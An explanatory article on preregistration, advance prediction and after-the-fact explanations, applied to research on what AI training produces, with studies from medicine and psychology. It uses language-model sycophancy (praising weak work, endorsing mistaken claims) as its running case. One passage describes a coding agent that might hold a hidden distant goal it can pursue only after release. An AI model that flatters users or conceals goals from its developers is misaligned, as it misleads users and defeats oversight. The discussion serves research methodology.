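# Preregistration and advance prediction in experiments on what AI training produces

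## What is an after-the-fact story about training?

An after-the-fact story about training is an explanation of why training gave an AI system some behaviour, made by people who already know the behaviour and have not tested the explanation on anything new. Preregistration and advance prediction are meant to distinguish such stories from explanations that have passed a test. Researchers record what they expect and how they will judge the outcome before a training run or an experiment. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate in the early 2010s, and machine learning researchers have since begun to use it.

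### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. The model's parameters are the strengths of the connections between units, and they start out random. During training, the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters as it goes. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), training involves trillions of these small adjustments.

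The number that training drives down is the loss. For a single word it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that word; at a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The classic algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of text, works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger (the gradient), and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

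new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

This phase is called pre-training, and a network that has gone through only pre-training is called a base model. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample conversations. Often, people later compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model's parameters to raise the score, or reward, that the reward model gives its answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Copies of the model that developers save during training are called checkpoints.

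Parts of training are random, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so researchers can repeat a run with the same seed or change the seed to get different choices. Naomi Saphra, then a research fellow at Harvard University, told Quanta Magazine that little things early in training can send a model in a direction it cannot recover from, and that a lot of research ignores variation between runs.

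People often say that training "selects for" a behaviour, by analogy with natural selection. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains what this can mean. Some pattern of computation inside the network makes certain actions more likely, such as reaching for trash when trash is near, and training strengthens the pattern if those actions earn reward. But reward depends on what the model does, not why. In the essay's simplified picture of a coding agent, three different sets of motives would all earn the maximum reward: a desire for reward itself, a desire for some distant goal that the model can serve only if its developers release it, and a patchwork of narrow habits that together score well. These could lead to very different behaviour after release, and the record of rewards doesn't show which of them the model has.

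### Just-so stories

In an invented case, a company fine-tunes a model on human ratings, and the finished model flatters its users by praising weak essays and endorsing mistaken opinions. Perhaps the raters liked flattery and scored it highly, so training strengthened the tendency. Or flattery may already have been common in the pre-training text, in fan letters and gushing reviews, and the ratings left the tendency in place. Or the raters may have rewarded politeness, which also increased flattery because the two share so many phrases.

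Each of these accounts fits the one known fact. If the model had turned out curt, people could have explained that too. They could have said that raters like brevity, that internet forums are full of rudeness, or that bluntness is a side effect of learning to be concise.

Biologists have argued over explanations of this kind since the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*. The best-known attack on them is *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where arches meet, and they are by-products of the design, though their decoration can make them look like its purpose. The paper criticises the habit of breaking an organism into separate traits and proposing a story for each about how natural selection favoured it. If a trait looked less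 than optimal, adaptationists attributed this to a trade-off between competing demands, and so explained even imperfection as a product of adaptation. Their opponents, the pluralists, give weight to historical accident and to genetic and developmental constraints as well as to selection.

Critics call the suspect explanations just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's 1902 children's book. Many writers credit the label to the 1979 paper, but Olson and Arroyo-Santos, in *How to Study Adaptation and Why to Do It That Way*, found no mention of it there; Gould used it in other essays. They describe two complaints about such stories. One is that they are circular. For example, giraffes are said to have long necks because selection favoured long necks among their ancestors, and the evidence for that selection is that giraffes have long necks. The other is that several stories can explain the same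 trait. Long necks might have helped giraffes reach high leaves, or helped males win fights over females, and we cannot tell which from the neck alone.

Olson and Arroyo-Santos distinguish a solid explanation from a just-so story by the amount and variety of direct evidence for it. They do not conclude that biologists should stop explaining traits. Even the best account of an adaptation assumes ancestral populations that nobody will ever observe, and biologists accept the assumption because it would explain the data so well.

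Both complaints carry over to the flattering model. Its developers know the reward and see the behaviour. They infer from the model's flattery that the raters liked it, then use that preference to explain the flattery. Saphra drew the parallel with biology in the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, which criticises explanations of neural networks based only on the finished product. Without the history of a system, she wrote, it is "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that serves no function. For example, some networks that classify images contain neurons that respond strongly only to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to keep such neurons from forming, even though the network might seem to need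 them.

Saphra nearly made this mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results formed distinct clusters that handled new inputs differently. The team suspected that each run became trapped in one of several regions, but one cluster might equally have consisted of slow runs that would later move to the other. To decide between these explanations, the team looked at several checkpoints and found that models central to a cluster grew more strongly connected to it during training. Saphra advises repeating any analysis of a finished model on checkpoints from earlier in training, but adds that causal claims also require interventions.

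After-the-fact stories about AI training are easier to test than those about evolution. A developer can keep the ratings and checkpoints from a training run and repeat it with one thing changed, but nobody can rerun the evolution of the giraffe's neck. The obstacle is lack of access, because companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints and outsiders hardly ever see more than one run of a large model.

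Researchers have begun to test all three explanations of flattery, which they call sycophancy, on real models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether raters prefer sycophancy in three collections of human ratings. In the collection with the widest gap, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. In the collection with the narrowest gap, the difference was 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly disfavoured it. The explanation may therefore hold for only some raters. A weak average preference doesn't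 rule it out either, since training can magnify that preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-reward answers.

The natural way to test whether the habit comes from earlier data is to measure base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions and 13 checkpoints from five model families. When a question included someone's claim about the answer, every base model already favoured the claimed answer, and did so more strongly when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. That tendency therefore comes from pre-training. However, base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected, while every later checkpoint gave it up more often than its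 base model did. Even this increase is not clear evidence that the raters are responsible, because in one family the habit was strongest after fine-tuning on example answers, and the preference training that followed reduced it.

The politeness explanation has support too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also made models more sycophantic. The instructions for making answers warmer required all facts to stay unchanged, but they also called for validating the user's feelings, which is already close to flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against automated graders. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the grading criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The team had picked those values because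 they were likely to have this effect, and randomly drawn values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

### HARKing and researcher degrees of freedom

A researcher who sees the flattery and then blames the raters does nothing wrong by reporting that explanation, as long as the paper says it came after the results. It is wrong to present it as the hypothesis that the experiment set out to test. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. *The Costs of HARKing* compares it to a Texan who shoots at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends that he is a good shot.

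HARKing need not be deliberate. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) point out in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that hindsight bias can produce it in people who believe they expected the result all along. Bell and Kampman (2021) write in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that in machine learning it may involve testing various ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, or choosing a favorable performance metric or dataset.

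This room for choice is called researcher degrees of freedom. It includes the choices of data, measure, model, prompt and statistical test that researchers can change after looking at results. A team studying the flattering model has to decide whether flattery means praise, agreement or backing down, which prompts to use, who or what grades the answers, and which checkpoints and seeds to include. Suppose a new set of ratings has no effect on flattery, and the team tries twenty independent measures, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

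The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, models that had gone through the later stages of training changed their answers less often than their base versions when the question contained a wrong suggestion, mainly because they held their answers more firmly to begin with. They changed their answers more often than the base versions when the user objected afterwards. Yao and colleagues reported both results. A team that had seen both but reported only one could have claimed either that later training reduces sycophancy or that it causes it.

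Research that uses this freedom to look for new hypotheses is exploratory. Confirmatory research deliberately restricts the freedom and tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, using data other than those that suggested it. For example, a team is exploring when it reads transcripts and notices that the model flatters, and that it flatters most about poetry. To confirm the point about poetry, the team would need new prompts and a measure chosen beforehand. Lange and colleagues regard both modes as essential and see a continuum between them. They complain, based partly on a survey of 115 biostatistics articles, that most published studies of statistical methods are exploratory, even if some appear confirmatory.

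### Four ways to commit in advance

| Practice | What goes on record | Who makes the record | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Hypotheses, design and analysis plan, with a time stamp | The researchers who will do the study | Before the results exist, or before the researchers have seen them |
| Registered report | A full study plan that reviewers have accepted for publication | The researchers, together with a journal or workshop | Before the experiments |
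| Forecasting survey | Predictions of a study's results | People who have not seen the results, often outside experts | Before the results come out, though the experiment may be over |
| Numerical forecast of a run | A figure for the outcome, such as the final loss | Usually the team that trains the model | Before the run has produced the outcome |

In a preregistration for the flattering model, the team might commit to removing from the ratings every comparison that the more flattering answer won, then training five models on the rest, each with a different seed. It would measure flattery on a fixed list of prompts and drop its claim that the raters caused the flattery unless the rate fell by at least a third. The team would then deposit the plan in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework. It could still change the plan later, but any difference between what it registered and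 what it did would be a deviation. Outsiders can spot deviations by comparing the paper with the plan, if the plan was detailed enough.

With a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods before there are results to sway them, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, even if the team finds no drop in flattery. Bell and Kampman thought early criticism would be especially welcome in machine learning because computation was getting more expensive. Some conference workshops have tried this kind of review.

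A forecasting survey records what other people expected, but it doesn't limit what the experimenters do with their data. Before the company publishes its figures, someone might ask fifty researchers how often the model will praise a bad essay. If most of them answer 5% and the true rate is 40%, they will find it hard to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

Numerical forecasts of a training run usually rest on a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to computing power, model size or the amount of data. Developers fit the formula to small runs and use it to predict the result of a large one. The company could do the same with flattery by measuring it in a series of smaller models, extending the curve and writing down 30% for the large model. If the large model then measured 30%, the curve would have passed a real test. But the raters, the earlier data and the politeness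 training would all still be possible causes, because the forecast did not depend on which of them was responsible.

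## Why should a prediction count for more than an explanation fitted afterwards?

Preregistration and forecasting rest on the assumption that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory's author did not know the result beforehand. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They call a result a prediction if nobody had observed it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if the author already knew it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that luck could never explain why a theory got a surprising prediction right, so the theory had to be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should carry little weight with scientific thinkers.

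Whewell's claim was too strong, since Ptolemy's astronomy and other false theories have made impressive predictions. The modern dispute is over a narrower question. If two people hold the same theory and have the same evidence, but one proposed the theory before the evidence came in and the other afterwards, does the first have better support for it?

### The case that only logic matters

John Maynard Keynes thought a prediction should not count for more, and in 1921 he called its special virtue "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some reason for it, drawn from earlier knowledge, so both that reason and the new data support the hypothesis. If the hypothesis was only a guess, Keynes argued, proposing it first adds no support.

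Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, finds that 30% are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well.

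The urn differs from a just-so story because we already have good reason to think that the draws are random, and we need the data only to settle one number. John Worrall has built a general account on this difference. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can find it by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark fringes. Those fringes support the completed theory only if there is separate reason to believe that light is a wave. If the theory, with that wavelength, also gives the right result for a one-slit experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself. The explanation that raters caused a model's flattery resembles the sodium case, because its author infers what the raters liked from what the model does.

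On this account, old evidence can support a theory as a prediction would, if the theory's author did not build the theory to fit it. Philosophers call evidence that meets this condition use-novel. For example, astronomers had long known that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's followers had to add extra circles to the orbits and adjust them to fit this observation. But it follows directly from Copernicus's claim that the Earth and the other planets orbit the sun, since we watch from a planet that periodically passes the others. The observation therefore supported Copernicus as a prediction would.

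Critics such as Jarrett Leplin object that use-novelty makes a theory's standing depend on its author's knowledge and intentions. In Worrall's mature version, the test is whether anyone would need the result to construct the theory, regardless of what its author did. Readers can often judge this from the published argument.

### The case that timing is evidence

Patrick Maher's 1988 thought experiment is the best-known argument that it matters whether a prediction comes before the evidence. One person watches 99 coin flips that form an irregular sequence, then recites them and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have the same hypothesis and the same evidence, yet nearly everyone would put more trust in the second person's prediction of the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips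 correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is more likely that the second person has a reliable way to predict coin flips than that they guessed correctly by luck, however rare such methods may be.

Marc Lange replied by changing the sequence so that heads and tails strictly alternate. If both people expect the pattern to continue, we trust them about equally. In Lange's view, the irregular list looks like an arbitrary conjunction, in which confirming one claim lends no support to the rest. When someone predicts such a list correctly, we learn that something connects the items after all. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall rejects both analyses. He argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

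Much of this disagreement is about whether prediction is valuable in itself (strong predictivism) or only as a sign of something else that is valuable (weak predictivism). Keynes and Howson attacked the strong version. Roger White calls the weak version uncontroversial, but he also argues that prediction would still carry some weight with a fully informed observer, because even experts cannot tell exactly how reliable their own methods are.

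Peter Lipton proposed that successful prediction is a sign that nobody fudged the theory. A theory that predicted a result didn't have to be repaired to fit it. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. The fudge is obvious now, but scientists are poor judges of how well their own repairs fit the rest of a theory.

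Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more exact version of this worry. Measurements contain random error, and a curve with enough adjustable numbers can follow the errors as well as the underlying pattern. It then fits the old data beautifully and predicts new data badly. Statisticians guard against this with scores such as the Akaike information criterion, here in the form that Hitchcock and Sober use:

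score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

By this score, a curve with ten adjustable numbers beats a curve with two only if it makes the data more than about 3,000 times as probable, since the natural logarithm of the probability has to rise by more than 8.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data from the start. If we can compute the scores of both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. If we know neither the theories nor how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Nobody can count the adjustable parts of a verbal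 explanation of what training did to a model, so the indirect evidence from timing matters more for such explanations.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows where timing enters. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one than under the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an experiment has five possible outcomes. Story A assigns outcome 1 a probability of 0.8 and each of the other four 0.05. A rival story assigns each outcome 0.2. Both start with a probability of 0.5. If outcome 1 occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of A, and its probability rises to 0.8. If any other outcome occurs, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.2 = 1/4, and A's probability falls to 0.2.

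Now suppose the researcher chose A after seeing the result, from a family of five equally plausible stories, one for each outcome. Each story gives its own outcome a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05, so whatever happened, the researcher would have had a story that gave it 0.8. Before the experiment, the family as a whole gave outcome 1 a probability of (0.8 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.2, the same as the rival did. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so we have learned nothing about whether the family is closer to the truth than the rival.

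Keynes's followers could correctly point out that A made the result four times as probable as the rival did, no matter when anyone thought of it. If the family and the rival each start at a probability of 0.5, each of the family's five stories starts at 0.1. After outcome 1, A rises to 0.4, the other four fall to a combined 0.1, and the rival stays at 0.5. The odds of A against the rival have risen fourfold, from 1:5 to 4:5, but A is still less probable than the rival. It would be a mistake to start A at even odds, as if it had been the only candidate. A time stamp therefore doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but it gives readers better information about the starting odds.

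Registration can also be useless. If A and the rival both give outcome 1 a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, even if the team registered the prediction and it came true. The same happens with a vague story that fits all five outcomes equally well.

| Case | Probability given to the result | Probability the rival gave it | Likelihood ratio | A probability of 0.5 becomes |
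|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A, registered; outcome 1 occurs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Story A, registered; another outcome occurs | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Family of five, with one story picked afterwards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Registered prediction that the rival also makes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vague story, registered | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Readers rarely know how many other explanations or analyses a researcher could have used. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, calculated how much this uncertainty weakens a positive result. They imagine a reader who gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and knows that the study would find supporting evidence 80% of the time if it were. If the reader also knows that a false hypothesis would produce such evidence only 1% of the time (the false-alarm rate),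 a positive result raises the probability to 90%. If the reader knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 1% and 100%, with every value equally likely, the result raises the probability to only 22% on average. Knowing the rate also helps when a study is partly exploratory. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a positive result raises the probability to 31% if the reader knows the rate, and to 15% if the reader knows only that it is at least that high.

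The uncertain reader in this calculation is very suspicious. Someone who considers every false-alarm rate from 1% to 100% equally likely expects a rate of about 50%, and that expectation lowers the figure. A reader with some trust in the researchers would gain less from a preregistration.

### Severe tests and the number of attempts

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges evidence by the severity of the test. A test is severe if the hypothesis would very probably have failed it, or fitted the data less well, had it been false. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) justifies preregistration on this ground but denies that researchers must always name a hypothesis in advance. When police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, the same data identify and incriminate the suspect, but the test is still severe because an innocent person would almost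 certainly not match. Mayo similarly once identified the type of car that had dented a 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent.

An explanation fitted afterwards counts for less when a search would probably turn up a pattern even if there were no real effect. One study compared many aspects of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance.

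If *k* independent tests each have a false-alarm rate of α, and no real effects exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, gives the example of three tests at the 5% level, where the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. For the previous section's twenty measures of flattery, the chance was 64%, so the lowest severity the procedure guarantees drops from 0.95 for a single test to 0.36. Measures taken on the same model usually overlap, which makes the chance smaller, though still above 5%.

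In terms of likelihood ratios, a positive result from a single test that detects real effects 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. Learning only that at least one of twenty tests came out positive gives a ratio of at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, and that assumes a real effect would always produce at least one positive result. Researchers can correct for this by testing each measure at 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to just under 5%. But readers can check the correction only if they know there were twenty tests.

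Some statisticians deny that the count matters. By the likelihood principle, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data, so it doesn't matter what else the researcher planned or might have done. The disagreement is sharpest over optional stopping, where researchers check their results repeatedly and stop collecting data once they like what they see. If they continue long enough, they will always reach a significant result. Followers of the likelihood principle interpret the final data as if the sample size had been fixed in advance. Mayo objects that their measure of evidence stays the same even though optional stopping raises the chance of reaching it in error. Richard Royall, who accepts the principle, replies that such chances matter for planning a study but not for interpreting its results.

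However, the principle does not justify running twenty tests and reporting only one. Readers then have to judge how probable that report was, which depends on how the researcher chose which test to report.

Rubin mainly argues that preregistration does not improve severity as Karl Popper defined it. Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the result given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If the rival in the worked example stands in for background knowledge, the severity is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. It stays the same no matter when the researcher thought of story A or how many other tests they ran. Popper relied on other scientists, with different biases, to criticise the claim. That works best when they can repeat the experiment, but few outsiders can repeat the training of a large model.

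Rubin also argues that preregistration fails by Mayo's standard if researchers are allowed to depart from their plans. For example, a researcher might switch to a better statistical test when the data violate an assumption. But other samples would have called for other changes, so nobody can say how many tests the procedure includes or what its false-alarm rate is. Rubin concludes that a flexible plan is no better than none. That follows if readers want an exact error rate, but the plan still helps them make a rougher judgement, because they can see what changed and ask whether the original analysis would have given the same answer.

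### Can preregistration repair a weak theory?

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and colleagues reject two common arguments for preregistration: that it solves statistical problems such as multiple testing, and that it makes researchers think harder about their theories. They argue that a statistical test can only be as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory it represents. If that link is weak, better statistics will do little for the theory, and there is little reason to expect preregistration to produce a better theory.

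Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, give the example of a correlation between two columns of an unlabelled data set. A strong statistical result implies that the correlation would appear again in another sample from the same population. But without a theory, we don't know what the population is or which changes in conditions would make the correlation disappear. They also defend explanations proposed after the results, because existing observations can rigorously test an explanation that has implications beyond the facts that prompted it. In their view, psychology's after-the-fact explanations are often bad because its theories are often bad, whether they are proposed before or after the results.

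Eric-Jan Wagenmakers grants that preregistration does not solve every problem, but thinks it helps researchers check whether a result is sound before they build a theory on it. In *The Pros and Cons of Preregistration*, he adds that without it researchers do not notice that they are cherry-picking among hypotheses. Donkin and Szollosi respond that bias also enters through the choice of question, the design and the interpretation. That is true, but it does not show that removing one source of bias is pointless. A team that has unknowingly picked the best of twenty measures may be trying to explain an effect that does not exist.

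Daniël Lakens makes a more modest case for preregistration in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019). He holds that its purpose is to let other people judge how capable a test was of proving the claim wrong. Registering a study does not alone make it better, and may reveal that it was completely uninformative. Hitting a dartboard as promised is less impressive than hitting the bullseye as promised. Similarly, registration proves that a prediction came before the result, but the researcher still has to make the prediction narrow.

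Lakens gives a hypothetical case in which theory and timing both matter. A team registers a straight-line relationship between two variables, fails to find it, and reports a curve instead. A reviewer who has seen the same curve in other data is inclined to believe it. The reviewer then finds that the team stopped collecting data earlier than planned, and that only one of the eight versions of the outcome measure in the data set gives a significant curve. The reviewer now suspects selective reporting. Background knowledge made the late hypothesis credible, and the registration helped the reviewer see how much freedom the team had used.

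A registered plan can also create false confidence. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* considers data that give different answers under equally justifiable analyses. It is reasonable to conclude that such data cannot settle the question, but a team that registered only one of those analyses is less likely to conclude this. Yao and colleagues' two measures of sycophancy gave opposite results, which shows how easily the same problem could arise with language models.

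Timing matters because an explanation fitted afterwards can hide selection. Readers see one story or one test and do not know how many others the researcher could have reported. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* points out that registering a prediction clarifies how the researcher constructed the hypothesis, while registering an analysis plan clarifies how the researcher produced the evidence. A record of everything the team tried would give readers some of the same information, if they could be sure it was complete.

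Vagueness is a separate problem, and preregistration does not fix it. Popper complained that defenders of Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could adjust them to explain anything that happened. Peikert and colleagues, who favour preregistration even for exploratory work, agree that some theories make no risky predictions and that registration will not change this. If a team registers the claim that a new set of ratings will "affect" a model's behaviour, nobody can accuse it of inventing the claim afterwards, but almost any result would support it. To test its explanation, the team would have to derive from it a result that rival explanations make improbable.

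## Has preregistration changed results in medicine and psychology?

If researchers often choose their hypotheses and measures after seeing the results, fewer studies should report success once researchers have to choose beforehand. Researchers have tested this in medicine, where the law and many journals require trials to be registered, and in psychology and economics, where registration is more often voluntary. The share of studies reporting success fell steeply in some comparisons and did not change in others.

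### Heart trials before and after compulsory registration

A US law of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where investigators state a trial's secondary outcomes and its primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered before publication, only 2 (8%) did.

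The secondary outcomes suggest how registration could have caused this. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the investigators had been free to choose their main measure at the end, they might have reported successes about as often as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the decline. A drug looks weaker beside an effective treatment than beside a placebo, but about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods (60% and 64%). Industry funding should make results look better, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show what caused the decline.

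Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, so nobody could have registered them at the outset. The outcomes also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, but only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. Most of the other later trials had to show fewer deaths, heart attacks or similar events, which is harder.

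Other evidence from medicine is mixed. In an unpublished study, Fang and Humphreys compared results from before and after medical journals began to require registration, and found no change in how the results clustered around the usual significance thresholds. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the bias associated with a drug trial's sponsor. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies.

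More recent counts confirm that large trials often find no benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), the treatment did significantly better on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) covers 35 fertility trials from four leading medical journals, and 25 of those trials had no significant primary result. The share of trials without one rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, but the first period contained only five trials, and later trials were much larger. Neither count compares registered trials with unregistered ones.

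### Registered reports in psychology

The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer them, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). After a journal accepts the plan, authors can make only minor changes to it, and only with the editor's approval. They can still add exploratory analyses at the end.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers chosen at random from those that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

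A simple formula shows why 96% is suspicious. Suppose a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, each study has the same chance of detecting a real effect (its power), and false hypotheses produce a false alarm 5% of the time. Then

share of positive results = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

With a power of 80%, the share of positive results could not exceed 80% even if every hypothesis were true. A share of 44% would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true. Part of the excess may come from how results were counted. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, point out that Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive.

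Journals and authors can also produce an excess of positive results by leaving negative ones unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones. If half of all trials were positive, these publication rates would make 67% of the published trials positive, even if nobody had altered an analysis. Registered reports remove this selection and also restrict what researchers can do with their data, so Scheel and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the two effects.

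The comparison also doesn't prove that the format caused the difference. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and they may do so more often when they doubt a hypothesis or want to recheck an old finding. Reviewers also improve the designs. To isolate the effect of the format, someone would have to assign research teams to it at random.

Poor quality probably doesn't explain the lower success rate of registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty. In half of the pairs, the two papers shared a lead or corresponding author or a journal, which reduces the influence of who chose the format.

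### Preregistration without advance review

Most preregistered studies don't go through such a review. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 psychology studies of this kind with 193 unregistered studies that cited similar literature and appeared in the same year. In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in the others. Two earlier comparisons had found a difference, but both had mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations.

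| Comparison in psychology | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | Over 60% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

The figures in different rows are not directly comparable. Scheel and colleagues looked at one hypothesis per paper, while van den Akker and colleagues included many minor results, which tend to be positive less often. Van den Akker and colleagues also counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in preregistered studies, but nearly everything in the results section of the other studies.

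Their estimate is also imprecise. If the rate of positive results without preregistration is 68%, their 99% confidence interval allows a rate with preregistration anywhere from about 55% to 79%. The study therefore provides no evidence that ordinary preregistration reduces the rate of positive results, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

Preregistered studies did differ in their planning. In 55% of them, the researchers had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 instead of 116. Van den Akker and colleagues note that people who preregister may simply be more careful. The team departed from its own registered analysis by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect, but it disclosed the change and also reported the registered analysis, which gave almost the same answer.

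In economics, registering a trial and writing a detailed analysis plan are separate steps. Researchers who use the American Economic Association's register must give basic information, but the plan is optional. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals from 2018 to 2021. They classed 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

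The team looked for signs of selection just above the 5% significance threshold. A result crosses this threshold when the estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Without selection, the number of results should change smoothly across the threshold. A jump just above it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until their results crossed it, or that journals preferred papers whose results did. Preregistration alone made no clear difference. The proportion of results near the threshold that fell above it was only 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in others, well within chance. Among preregistered trials, the proportion was about 10 points lower in those with a plan.

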